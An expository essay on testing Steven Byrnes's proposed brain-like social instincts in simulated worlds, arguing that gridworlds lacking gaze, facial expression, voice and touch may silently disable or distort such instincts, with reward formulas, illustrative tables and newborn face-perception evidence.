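# Gaze, facial expression, tone of voice and touch in simulated worlds for testing social instincts

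## What does it mean to test social instincts in a simulated world?

A social instinct is an innate disposition to find some interactions with others rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. The wish for company after days alone is probably one, and so is the discomfort most people feel when someone nearby cries. Some AI safety researchers want to identify the brain circuits behind such dispositions, write them as code and install them in artificial agents that learn. The natural place to test this code first is a simulated world, a program in which software agents move about, look for food, meet one another and learn from the results. An experimenter gives the agents a candidate instinct, lets them learn, and checks whether they share or help more than agents that lack it.

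Human social instincts evolved among people who could see each other's eyes and faces, hear each other's voices and touch each other. Most simulated worlds have none of these signals, so an instinct that depends on them may have nothing to respond to.

### Two subsystems and a formula

The plan draws most on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI whose learning and motivation would run on algorithms similar to the brain's. This category excludes today's language models. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, argues that they get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn from rewards and keep learning for as long as it ran. He thinks the algorithms are so different that success in making one kind of AI behave well tells us little about the other.

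Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch. He estimates that the Learning Subsystem (cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and related areas) makes up more than 90% of the brain. At first it contributes almost nothing useful, and it learns its whole picture of the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives and reactions. Short-term predictors connect the two subsystems. Byrnes describes them in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* as circuits that learn to anticipate a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives.

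A brain would need such predictors to connect innate reactions to the concepts it learns. Adam Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after blundering in front of a scientist he admires. The shame depends on an innate reaction, but no gene could contain the concept "admired scientist", which is part of one person's learned picture of a modern society. In Byrnes's proposal, the Steering Subsystem has its own senses, including the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that reacts quickly to motion, threats and faces without having learned what a face is. The predictors learn which of the brain's acquired concepts tend to precede these innate reactions, and in time the concepts alone can set off the reactions. Even a refined social feeling would therefore trace back to a simple sensory trigger.

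Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch, as the theory assumes. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who think it does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution gave the mind specialised modules. If they are right, an instinct might draw on a richer innate understanding of other people, and a list of simple triggers would be a poor guide to what a test world needs. Marblestone points to a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put its detailed instructions there, though counting cell types does not show what any one circuit does. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details.

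From this picture Byrnes derives a possible route to safe AI, which he calls the "social-instinct AGI" path. On the alternative path, programmers decide what the AI should want and try to make it want that. Here they would reverse-engineer the innate drives beneath human compassion and moral feeling, leave out the ones nobody would miss in a machine (schadenfreude, the lust for power), and install the rest. He sums up the proposal in a formula that he admits is somewhat oversimplified:

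(appropriate innate social instincts) + (appropriate life experience) = (AGI with prosocial goals and values)

Neither instincts nor upbringing alone determines how an animal or a child turns out. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results, because the animals lacked the instincts on which a human upbringing acts. Children with ordinary instincts form quite different ideas of a good life depending on where they grow up.

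Proposals differ on what life experience to give the AI. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 to reverse-engineer the social drives first and then raise the AI in a human family. Jilk's later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, again recommends raising it much like a child, in a caring environment. One of the 2017 co-authors has since abandoned the approach as inadequate, partly because the instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and partly because humans behave well only within certain societies. Byrnes thinks a family would probably work but doubts that it is practical. If a brain-like AGI ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could go through twenty years of experience in about a week, and thousands of hours of live conversation with humans would then take up most of the training time. He wonders whether it could watch videos of people instead.

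In a family, people encounter faces, voices and touch without anyone planning for them. Video keeps the faces and voices, but the people in it never look back at the viewer or answer. A simulated world includes faces, voices and touch only if its programmers put them in.

### Rewards, grids and what a grid leaves out

Most such experiments use reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. At each step *t* the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a reward *r*ₜ. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Learning consists in searching for the policy with the highest expected value of

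*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The reward function is the piece of code that works out the reward, usually from the current state and action. It can stand in for a bodily need: in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents earn reward by bringing an internal variable closer to its set point, as a hungry animal does by eating.

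In Byrnes's account, innate drives belong in the reward function, and everything the agent comes to want develops from them. His example is the game-playing program MuZero, which would make random moves forever if every reward were zero, and would never begin to pursue justice. A social instinct in code is therefore an extra term in the reward function whose value depends on other agents. That term can respond only to information it receives, so a formula for reacting to faces has no effect if the state contains no faces, even if the formula is accurate neuroscience. A programmer could let the reward function read a partner's hunger directly from the simulator's memory, but brains have no such access to one another, so the experiment would test a different mechanism.

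The usual test world is a gridworld, a simulated world made of square cells in which symbols or coloured tiles represent agents and objects. Gridworlds are easy to inspect, and they run fast, which matters because trial and error takes many trials. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) uses a seven-by-seven map with a wall around the edge. One of its tests places two agents on the map with a single food tile. The array below shows how one of the agents might receive this scene, using illustrative numbers: 0 for an empty cell, 1 for wall, 2 for food, 3 for the agent itself and 4 for the other agent.

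```
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 0 0 0 0 0 1
1 0 3 0 0 0 1
1 0 0 0 2 0 1
1 0 0 0 4 0 1
1 0 0 0 0 0 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

A person standing where the 3 is would notice whether the other was facing the food or facing them, and whether they had just made eye contact. They would see whether the other's face was tense or friendly, and whether the other was a child or an adult, or looked thin. They might hear a sigh, or a word whose tone mattered more than its meaning. If both reached for the food, they would feel the other's arm and could tell a shove from a pat. The 49 numbers include none of this. They do give the other agent's position and, over several steps, its movement. They also include a ready-made label marking one cell as an agent, which no human eye receives.

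Most of the missing items belong to four channels, or kinds of sensory signal, through which one agent shows another where it is attending or what it feels. Gaze is the direction of the eyes, usually along with the head, and includes eye contact. Facial expression is the changing arrangement of brows, eyelids, mouth and cheeks. Tone of voice, or prosody, is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timbre of speech, as distinct from its words. Wordless sounds such as sobs and laughter are similar enough to include with it. Touch is contact with the skin, and its pressure, speed and warmth can all matter.

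### The aintelope project

In June 2022, three members of Hamburg's effective altruism community began working on Byrnes's programme. *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”*, their August announcement by the software engineer Gunnar Zarncke, described a toy world and a simple learning agent modelled on Byrnes's scheme. The world ran on PettingZoo, a Python framework for environments with several agents. The group had also collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and elsewhere. They hoped to show that a fairly small set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in a single agent, and to find out whether instincts shorten training. They then planned to move to groups and try to produce prosocial behaviour, ideally with agents that acted as if they valued altruism or honesty.

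One of the two immediate next steps in the announcement was to add "different types of social cues" to get collaborative behaviour, though it did not specify which cues. Joel Pyykkö, an AI researcher who joined that October, argued in a comment on Byrnes's series, posted as jpyykko, that DNA could hardly contain a trigger such as "Rita won a trophy". In his view, the brain first has to classify Rita as a member of the group or a competitor, which requires the concept of an agent. A child would acquire that concept through early instincts that respond to pheromones, human voices and eyes. He imagined a chain of developmental windows in which babies spend about eight weeks learning the basics of seeing. Then a filter for eyes becomes active, and the baby links eyes with safety and smiles at its parents' faces. Later that window closes and new faces make the baby cry.

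Pyykkö wrote this in a forum comment and cited no studies for the timings. But if he is even roughly right about the order, a simulated world without eyes or voices lacks the first step in the sequence. This is easy to miss in a gridworld, because the label "4" gives the agent the concept it was supposed to learn from those signals.

He planned to test such chains in an environment like OpenAI's Gym, a common interface for reinforcement learning, but the work the project's members later published took another direction. The *aintelope project update* (2024) reports that the team worked as volunteers until September 2023. It describes a "savanna" environment, agents with several instincts at once and some exploration of 3D simulation, but no results on social cues. The benchmarks by Pihlakas and Pyykkö, partly funded through aintelope, deal mostly with food, drink, gold and danger. Their only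 measure of cooperation is a food-sharing test, whose agents have no faces, gaze or voices.

Roland Pihlakas, another member, then turned to language models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) asked them to keep several quantities in balance over many steps and found that they often began well but later drifted into maximising a single one. Zarncke now works on detecting agents in unlabelled data, a project that the Foresight Institute, a research funder, lists under his name for 2026. His program, described in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), sorts raw variables into clusters and checks whether each cluster has the kind of boundary an agent should have. It tends to merge agents that interact or share resources, whereas the "4" in the array assumes that agents have already been told apart. None of these publications tests whether an innate response to a social signal makes agents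 behave more socially.

### When the trigger never occurs

Suppose somebody did run that test in a gridworld. The reward function would have a bodily part and a social part:

*R* = *R*(body) + *R*(social)

Suppose the social part is zero unless eye contact triggers it, as eye contact does in one circuit that Byrnes proposes. The grid has no eyes, so the social part is always zero and *R* always equals *R*(body). Agents with the instinct therefore face exactly the same learning problem as agents without it. The experimenter finds no difference between the groups and may conclude that the instinct was badly specified, but a flawless or a nonsensical specification would have given the same result.

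Agents can also fail when no signal is missing. In the homeostasis test from the Pihlakas and Pyykkö benchmarks, agents must eat neither too little nor too much. When the layout changed between episodes, three standard learning algorithms scored around −91 or −92, about the same as an agent that moved at random (−90.75). A short set of handwritten rules scored 8.20, so the task was feasible. A social instinct could fail for the same reason, even in a world with many faces. Experimenters can easily rule out a missing trigger by counting how often the social term is nonzero.

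An agent can also pass a social test without having a social instinct. In the food-sharing test, only one agent can eat at a time, and an agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets the other eat. With changing layouts, the learning algorithms scored between about −82 and −90. The handwritten rules scored 41.50, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, scored 11.35 in the single trial the budget allowed, although nobody had given either of them a social instinct. In the sustainability test, where food grows back if agents leave enough of it, the random agent beat the handwritten rules by 9.04 to 0.64 because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map. A reader who saw only the scores might have credited it with restraint. To show that an instinct caused a result, an experimenter needs a second group of agents, identical except that the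 instinct is switched off, and evidence that the instinct's trigger occurred in the first group.

Byrnes expects tests in closed environments to add some evidence of safety but doubts that they would be enough by themselves. To judge how much they add, we first need to know which of the four channels a simulated world must contain for a test of a given instinct to be meaningful. Including all four would be the cautious choice, but it would require a lot of computation. Pihlakas and Pyykkö could train each learning algorithm 100 separate times on each benchmark, for about a million steps each time, because a step in their world changes a few numbers in a small grid. A world with moving faces, audible voices and skin that senses touch has far more to compute at every step.

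## How would an innate circuit use a face, a glance or a voice?

Whether a test world needs faces depends on the role faces play in an instinct. Seeing a face could be rewarding in itself, as sugar is, or it could train the agent to recognise something that it later responds to with no face in view. Byrnes set out a detailed proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), extended it in two essays in 2025, and has kept revising it, most recently in a May 2026 preprint with the same title. In his account, a face or a voice acts first as a trigger for a crude innate circuit, and eye contact also affects which social motive a person ends up with.

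### Concepts without labels

Suppose Sam's acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies Sam is stupid, and Sam immediately feels hurt. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) uses a similar remark to introduce the symbol grounding problem, which is how the brain connects unlabelled learned patterns to the right innate reactions. The hurt comes from the Steering Subsystem, but the insult exists only in the Learning Subsystem, as a pattern of activity that combines what Sam has learned about Rita, politics and the things people imply without saying them. Byrnes compares these learned concepts to a vast table with entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The same concept would have a different number in every brain, so no gene could contain an instruction to feel hurt when pattern 387294 becomes active.

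Saying that Sam's brain learns the connection is only a partial explanation, because this kind of learning needs a correct answer to compare each guess with, and something has to supply that answer. Knowing which region of the cortex is active doesn't help much either, because "Jun says that Xiu thinks you're cute" and "Jun says that Fang thinks you're cute" consist of the same kinds of data yet can set off very different feelings. Byrnes concedes that the problem might have no solution, in which case the cortex does not learn from scratch and his theory is wrong. Evolutionary psychologists who believe in innate modules would presumably draw that conclusion.

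The problem would also disappear if the hurt were a strategy Sam had learned because being well thought of is useful. Byrnes argues against this with everyday examples. He would be much more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his goals. Children want admiration from a very young age, often when it gets them nothing. These observations make an innate drive plausible, though a habit that children learn early and apply too widely might look much the same.

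### From a detector to a thought

Byrnes's solution starts from innate detectors in the Steering Subsystem, which genes can specify. These detectors respond to fairly simple patterns of blobs and motion, so one for venomous spiders would also fire at a centipede and would miss an odd-looking spider that kept still. Byrnes expects humans to have similar detectors for other humans, tuned to cues such as faces, gait, voices and touch. Nearly all animals have innate ways of mating with, fighting or huddling with their own species, so he is confident that they have some innate way to tell when one is near. He is less sure where the visual detectors are. His best guess is the superior colliculus, where there is some evidence for a face detector.

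Each detector turns on the same internal signal, the conspecific flag ("conspecific" means a member of the same species). In April 2026 Byrnes renamed it the "social attention reflex", because he now pictures it as a quick, involuntary event like a startle rather than a lasting state. Since a voice can turn on the flag as well as a face can, a test world might need only one channel at this stage.

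With detectors alone, Sam would be indifferent to anyone he could not currently see, hear or feel. Short-term predictors extend the detectors' reach. From whatever the Learning Subsystem is perceiving or thinking, a predictor guesses the coming innate signal, and the real signal then corrects the guess. For a single concept, the simplest rule that behaves this way is

*p* ← *p* + α(*g* − *p*)

where *p* is the prediction, *g* is what the innate circuit goes on to report (1 if it fires, 0 if it doesn't) and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. A real predictor would weigh a huge number of concepts at once.

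When a spider scuttles past, *g* is 1, and the prediction attached to the concept "spider" rises. Later, the word alone can produce a high prediction, and the Steering Subsystem can act on it as if the detector had fired. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". It explains why people become nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can turn on the conspecific flag.

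*Social drives 1* (2025) explains why a brain would need this step. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. The reaction has to spread from seeing a spider to knowing one is nearby before the brain computes its reward, or trial and error will undo it. Sympathy works the same way in Byrnes's account, since people can feel bad for a suffering friend who is far away.

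He says he has rock-solid confidence in the innate detectors, the predictors, and the division of the brain that both depend on.

### Reading someone else's feelings

The flag indicates only that somebody is there. To feel compassion, Sam also needs a signal of how the other person feels, in a form the Steering Subsystem can use.

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that the brain represents "I am happy" and "she is happy" in similar ways, so a predictor that has learned to expect reward from the first will respond somewhat to the second. If that were enough to produce empathy, a test world would need no special triggers. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). A baby who loves hugs may well feel good the first time it sees someone else get a hug, but no touch follows, so *g* is 0 and the prediction falls. A comment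 under Millidge's essay makes the same point about chocolate. Each time the brain expects a reward because someone else is eating chocolate, none arrives, and the error trains the expectation away. Adults form separate opinions of tofu and feta although the two look alike, and Byrnes thinks they are at least as good at telling their own meals from other people's.

He does accept that the concepts themselves go on overlapping. His proposal needs some way to use the overlap without unlearning it, and he finds one in attention. The Steering Subsystem, he suggests, can force attention towards or away from particular kinds of input, and can change a predictor's learning rate at the same moment. Suppose Sam's colleague Zoe walks in looking tense. The steps would be these:

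1. Earlier in his life, whenever Sam paid attention to his own body, one of his predictors learned which of his concepts went with actual stress. At all other times its learning rate was zero.
2. Zoe's face or voice sets off an innate detector, which turns on the conspecific flag. Sam's eyes and thoughts go to Zoe.
3. For a fraction of a second, the flag also withdraws his attention from his own bodily feelings.
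4. The part of his cortex that represents feelings, now cut off from his body, settles on whatever fits the rest of his thoughts. Those are about Zoe, so his concept of stress becomes active.
5. The predictor responds to the concept as it always does. A gate that opens only while the flag is on passes the result to the Steering Subsystem as a sign of what Zoe feels.

The learning rate is zero during steps 2 to 5, so Sam's own calm does not count as an error and the predictor keeps its sensitivity. The rate has to vary because someone reading a novel about an enraged hero may feel mild anger or none. If the predictor kept learning during the reading, it would lose its ability to recognize anger.

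Byrnes calls the signal in step 5 a transient empathetic simulation. It involves much less than ordinary empathy. Sam need not take Zoe's point of view or feel her stress for longer than an instant, and the signal can lead to envy as easily as kindness. It is also limited to feelings. Sam's Steering Subsystem has innate signals for arousal, pain and pleasure but none for saxophones, so it can't use the information if he imagines that Zoe is looking at one.

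In this model, the presence of a face turns on the flag through an innate detector. Sam infers Zoe's mood from her expression, but through associations he has learned, partly from noticing that he smiles when he is pleased. Byrnes doubts that particular expressions trigger innate reactions of their own, noting that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. In a simulated world, faces without expressions would turn on the flag but give the agent little information about mood.

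The agent also needs feelings of its own, because the predictor learns from them. This complicates the plan to leave the nastier human drives out of an AI. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 2* (2025) that leaving out any major emotion might damage the agent's ability to recognise it in others. He suspects that the AI may need some spite, at a very low level or only during training. He feels "pretty good", but not rock-solid, about attention and the simulation.

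### Illustration: a predictor that never meets a face

Suppose a programmer wants to avoid simulating faces, and instead hardcodes some of a predictor's initial settings and lets it adapt from there. The discussion under *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The “short-term predictor”* considers this option. Here *p* is the predicted strength of the conspecific flag when another agent comes into view. It starts at 0.5, and α is 0.1. The numbers in this example are arbitrary and only show how the learning rule behaves.

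The gridworld renders no faces, so the innate detector never fires and *g* = 0 at every encounter. Each encounter multiplies *p* by 0.9, so after *n* encounters *p* = 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. The right-hand column shows the same agent in a world where the detector fires every time.

| Encounters | *p* without faces | *p* with faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
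| 50 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

Agents in gridworld benchmarks often train for about a million steps. An instinct that fades within fifty encounters would be absent for nearly all of such a run, even though its code is correct. An experimenter who checked only at the start would find the flag half on and see nothing wrong, so a check is also needed late in training.

The decay occurs only if the learning rate stays above zero when agents meet (with α = 0, *p* would remain at 0.5) and the innate circuit overrules the prediction. Byrnes explains in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* how a predictor inside a closed loop can look further ahead, for instance to a meal in the next ten minutes. While the loop is closed, the predictor's own output replaces the innate signal, so *g* equals *p*, there is no error and nothing changes. Anyone who codes the circuit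 has to decide when the loop opens, which determines how fast the instinct decays in a world without faces.

### Compassion and spite

Once the Steering Subsystem has a signal for how another person seems to feel, it can attach a reward to it. Byrnes's main example is what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. Condensed into a formula that is simpler than his diagrams, it is

social reward = *C* × *F* × *A* × *V*

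*C* is the conspecific flag, 1 when on and 0 when off. *V* is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel. *F* is the friend-enemy parameter, an innate variable that is positive for people Sam regards as on his side and negative for people he hates. *A* is Sam's current physiological arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake.

Suppose *C* = 1, *A* = 0.5 and the other person is in distress, so *V* = −1. If *F* is 0.8, the reward is −0.4, so Sam finds his friend's pain unpleasant and has a motive to end it. If *F* is −0.8, the reward is +0.4, which is schadenfreude. Arousal explains why Sam might like his neighbour and his boss equally but care far more about his boss's mood. When *C* is 0, the reward is 0 whatever the other three factors are.

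Byrnes mostly leaves it to other instincts to explain how the brain sets *F*. One likely influence is whether a person benefits Sam. Someone who gives him food when he is hungry becomes associated with good things and moves towards "friend". A gridworld could provide that experience without any faces. Byrnes also thinks that more than the sign changes when *F* crosses zero. By analogy with the neurons for hunger and fullness, he pictures two groups of cells that inhibit each other, each with its own effects. In *Social drives 2* he says that these hypothetical groups are, to his knowledge, not yet known to science.

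Byrnes cites two animal studies that fit the circuit. In Márquez and colleagues (2015), rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and in Bartal and colleagues (2014), rats freed others from restraints only when they felt friendly towards them. He admits that a much simpler mechanism could explain both results. Rats might squeak in a certain way when happy, and the squeak itself might be rewarding to hear. In that case the squeak would trigger the reward directly, without any simulation of feelings, and a silent test world would remove the instinct however well the agents could see each other.

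Byrnes holds this part of the theory least firmly, calling the specific instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The theory is also hard to test on people. A commenter on *Social drives 1* suggested measuring whether stage fright grows with the number of faces looking at the speaker. Byrnes replied that he would find a positive or a negative result equally easy to explain, since looking at the audience might cause fear and fear might make speakers look away. Implementing the theory in code leaves less room for explaining either result after the fact, because the programmer has to fix the circuit before seeing what the agents do.

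### Why eye contact matters

The formula rewards Zoe's pleasure, whatever its cause, and does not include what she thinks of Sam. But people want to be admired as well as to have happy friends. Byrnes now thinks one circuit produces both desires because of when it fires, though he first assumed that the desire for admiration needed a separate drive.

Zoe may not know Sam is there when he hears her voice down the corridor or recognises her walk, but if she looks him in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about him. Byrnes proposes that the human brainstem has an innate detector for receiving eye contact. Each time it fires, Sam becomes sensitive to Zoe's feelings just when they are likely to be about him. Reinforcement learning credits whatever was on his mind just before the reward. If most of his social rewards come while Zoe is looking at him, the thought that best predicts them is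 "Zoe is pleased with me", and he comes to want that for its own sake.

Other signals share this property to some degree. A face turning towards Sam indicates attention even behind sunglasses, and so does a voice saying "hey" beside him. Byrnes expects such sensitivity to be very old, since a mouse that a fox has just noticed should stop hiding and run. When he shortened this part of the essay in April 2026, he based it on the broader observation that in conversation, or when someone stares at you from across the room, the flag may go on once a second or more, and the other person is usually thinking about you. Eye contact is the clearest case, and it also raises arousal, which multiplies the reward. That would explain why embarrassed people look away or cover their faces.

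*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output into four streams according to whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about Sam.

| | Thinking about Sam | Not thinking about Sam |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: Sam wants them to think well of him | Sympathy Reward: Sam wants them to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: Sam wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: Sam wants them to suffer |

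In Byrnes's account, the balance between compassion and the wish for admiration depends on which social cues a person responds to. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to distant voices but reacts reliably to eye contact. She would end up with a strong wish for admiration and less compassion. He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may respond strongly to people nearby but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. He presents this as an attempted explanation and has not checked the prediction from Phoebe's case that people with low arousal care more about status relative to compassion.

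### Illustration: taking gaze out of the mix

A simulated world can alter the same balance for every agent in it. In this example, whose numbers are again arbitrary, an agent's circuit fires 100 times in a day among friends: 40 because someone makes eye contact, 10 because someone calls to it, 30 because it sees someone who has not noticed it, and 20 because it overhears a conversation. Arousal is 2 when someone is addressing the agent and 1 otherwise. Multiplying firings by arousal gives the weight of each motive.

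| World | Approval | Compassion | Approval's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and voices | 80 + 20 = 100 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 67% |
| No eyes, but heads turn, and half the glances still register | 40 + 20 = 60 | 50 | 55% |
| No gaze at all | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| No gaze and no voices | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Without gaze, the agent goes from caring mostly about approval to caring mostly about others' happiness. This is because it has lost the approval motive. Its compassion stays at 50 in the table until the voices are removed too.

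Byrnes's account suggests that agents with compassion but no wish for approval might turn out meddlesome, though an experimenter who wanted kind machines might be glad to see them. He traces much of norm-following, as well as pride and the wish to get credit for helping, to Approval Reward, which he thinks also keeps sympathy in check. Sympathy alone gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but the thought of how the friend would feel about it holds them back. An experimenter who saw agents meddle in this way could reject the circuit for a fault caused by the missing eyes.

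Real gaze may matter less once an agent wants approval. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that people reward themselves by imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day. An imagined glance gives a much weaker reward than a real one, but people can imagine it when they are alone. A test world might therefore need eyes mainly while the agent is learning what approval is.

### How long does the trigger have to last?

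Filial imprinting in goslings is the best-known case of a trigger that works only briefly. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, goslings fix on a conspicuous object and afterwards follow it around. The object is usually their mother, but they have also fixed on boots and boxes. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* uses imprinting as an exercise in building an instinct from Byrnes's components.

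In Byrnes's sketch, a gosling has a predictor reserved for "mother" that receives mostly visual input. During the critical hours, a crude detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, fires whenever something roughly motherlike is in view, and the predictor learns what that thing looks like. After the window closes, the Steering Subsystem sends an error of zero whatever happens. In the learning rule, α is positive for three hours and then zero. The gosling is left with a detailed, permanent detector for one individual. The detector's output goes to a fixed place where innate circuits can use it, for instance to reward staying close. Byrnes feels strongly that the sketch is plausible but has not read the literature closely enough to say it is right.

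If a human social instinct worked like this, a programmer could render faces in a short early phase that needs a lot of computation, then run the rest of the experiment in a grid that needs little. The risk is that if the predictor missed faces during that phase, seeing them later wouldn't correct it, because it would have stopped learning.

The nursery idea also assumes that what the predictor learned continues to apply. A reader of the imprinting sketch objected that the Learning Subsystem never stops changing. If its concepts shift while the predictor stays frozen, the predictor will gradually come to respond to the wrong thing. Parents keep loving a child whose looks change completely, so at least some human predictors must keep learning. Byrnes considered a rule that would update the predictor to 100% whenever its confidence that the mother was in view exceeded 95%. He thought this might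 let the predictor track her as concepts drifted, or might leave it responding to noise. Another reader replied that mother geese hardly change their appearance, so a gosling's predictor may never need an update. An agent that moved from rendered faces to coloured tiles would face a far more abrupt change than any gosling does.

Byrnes's second exercise, on a young child's fear of strangers, needs the trigger to fire repeatedly. An innate detector signals that an adult is present, and the child is scared by default. The Steering Subsystem drops the fear if the predictors indicate safety. At the first meeting, the predictors have learned nothing about the stranger, so the child is frightened and they learn to predict fear around this person. Then the stranger stays, plays and does no harm. The fear subsides, the predictors learn that too, and at the third meeting the child is relaxed. Byrnes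 offers the sketch as practice and doesn't insist that children work this way.

If this circuit were put in a world where the detector never fires, the agent would never be afraid of anyone. It would approach strangers from the first step and look exceptionally sociable. The missing channel would make the test too easy to pass, because the experimenter would mistake the absence of fear for trust.

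A reader of Byrnes's main essay argued that someone who saw no faces for months, in person, in pictures or on a screen, would lose the signal that anchors learned empathy. Their concept of another's pain could then drift away from pain itself, until they became, "to be dramatic", a psychopath. Byrnes doubted that his theory makes a firm prediction. He thought representations might drift far more slowly, and noted that adults can still understand memories from decades ago, which suggests that the links remain basically stable after early childhood. Real cases of deprivation bear on this, but isolation is in one respect milder than life in a faceless gridworld, because a person alone has no encounters and so, in the simple learning rule, *p* stays where it was. An agent in the gridworld meets others constantly, and every meeting updates *p* with another *g* = 0.

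### Could another signal do the same job?

The learning rule doesn't refer to faces, so any signal that reliably accompanied other agents could serve as *g*, including the "4" that marks an agent's cell in a gridworld. If so, there would be little reason to simulate eyes and voices.

Much in Byrnes's model supports this objection. Several senses turn on the same flag, and the innate detectors are so crude that a gosling can imprint on a boot. The theory requires a trigger to occur when a person is present, but not to resemble one. Cecilia Heyes lends the objection some support from psychology in *Empathy is not in our genes*, where she argues that people learn the mechanism by which they match one another's feelings. If she is right, the agent's experience matters more than any innate list of signals, and a simulated world could teach the same thing through different experience.

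If the "4" were the trigger, *p* would climb towards 1, as in the right-hand column of the first illustration, and the flag would turn on whenever another agent was in view. But the "4" is the same whether the other agent is attending to the observer or to a piece of food, so it could turn on the flag without separating approval from sympathy. A substitute for eye contact would have to appear when the other agent attended to the observer and disappear when it stopped, and it would probably also have to raise arousal.

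The flag also opens a gate for information about the other agent's state. When Zoe looks tense, Sam knows from his own experience what feelings go with tension. If a grid world shows both a starving agent and a contented one as "4", the observer can use at most their movements to tell them apart. The world must therefore include some visible sign of the other's state, and the observer must be able to link that sign to its own feelings, for example by seeing the same sign on itself when it is hungry.

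A perfect label would also hide some of the circuit's likely failures. *Social drives 1* describes several ways in which sympathy fails to start. An observer may attend to a person's deformities instead of their face, so that the flag stays off and the observer never quite registers a person. An observer may also look away. People have a motive to do so because a friend's suffering is unpleasant, and Byrnes finds it harder to explain why they ever keep looking. People also make the opposite error, such as feeling concern for teddy bears. An agent that receives "4" for every other agent, and for nothing else, cannot fail to register another agent or mistake an object for one. If it also receives the whole map at every step, it cannot look away, so a circuit that would have taught it to ignore suffering could pass the test.

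## Which face and gaze signals work before any learning?

Byrnes expects the innate detectors to respond to simple patterns but doesn't specify which ones. The best evidence comes from babies in their first days and chicks hatched in the dark, because they have had little or no chance to learn. The chicks provide clearer evidence, since a two-day-old baby has already spent hours looking at its parents and any preference it shows could still come from very fast learning.

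### Three dark blobs

Psychologists study newborns by showing them two pictures side by side and timing how long they look at each. In a classic pair, one picture is a head-shaped outline with two blobs above one, like eyes and a mouth, and the other is the same outline with one blob above two. Newborns tend to look longer at the face-like one.

*Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* (Farroni, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) tested which features of the picture matter to babies between 13 hours and 7 days old. The schematic heads shown to the 105 babies were 14.5 cm wide and contained 2 cm squares. In this simplified sketch, # is dark and . is light.

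```
upright          inverted         upright, reversed

. . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    # # # # # # #
. # . . . # .    . . . # . . .    # . # # # . #
. . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    # # # # # # #
. . . # . . .    . # . . . # .    # # # . # # #
. . . . . . .    . . . . . . .    # # # # # # #
```

With dark squares on a white head, the babies looked longer at the upright pattern. With white squares on a black head they showed no preference, and changing the background from white to grey made no difference. Adding a 1 cm black square inside each white one, a little like an iris in the white of an eye, restored the preference. The babies then turned to the upright pattern 17.3 times on average, compared with 12.1 times for the inverted one.

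Photographs gave a similar result. Of 16 babies who saw a normal photograph of a woman's face beside a version with the features upside down, 15 looked longer at the normal one. When the photographs were shown as negatives, 9 of 15 did. Babies also preferred a face lit from above to the same face lit from below. Farroni and colleagues suggest that babies may be looking for the shadows that daylight casts around the eyes and mouth, or for the dark iris and white surround of an eye that is looking at them. Both explanations fit the results, and one mechanism could serve both purposes.

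The groups were small, with as few as 12 babies in a condition, and the researchers excluded another 44 babies, including 20 who looked almost entirely to one side. There may also be another explanation for the missing preference for reversed faces. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) points out that people more often see black regions as figures than as background, so reversing the contrast may make a pattern harder to make out. The small black squares are some evidence against this, because they restored the preference even though they made the picture darker still. If contrast does matter, a programmer could draw an agent with pale eyes on a dark head, recognise it as a face at once, and never notice that the detector doesn't respond to it.

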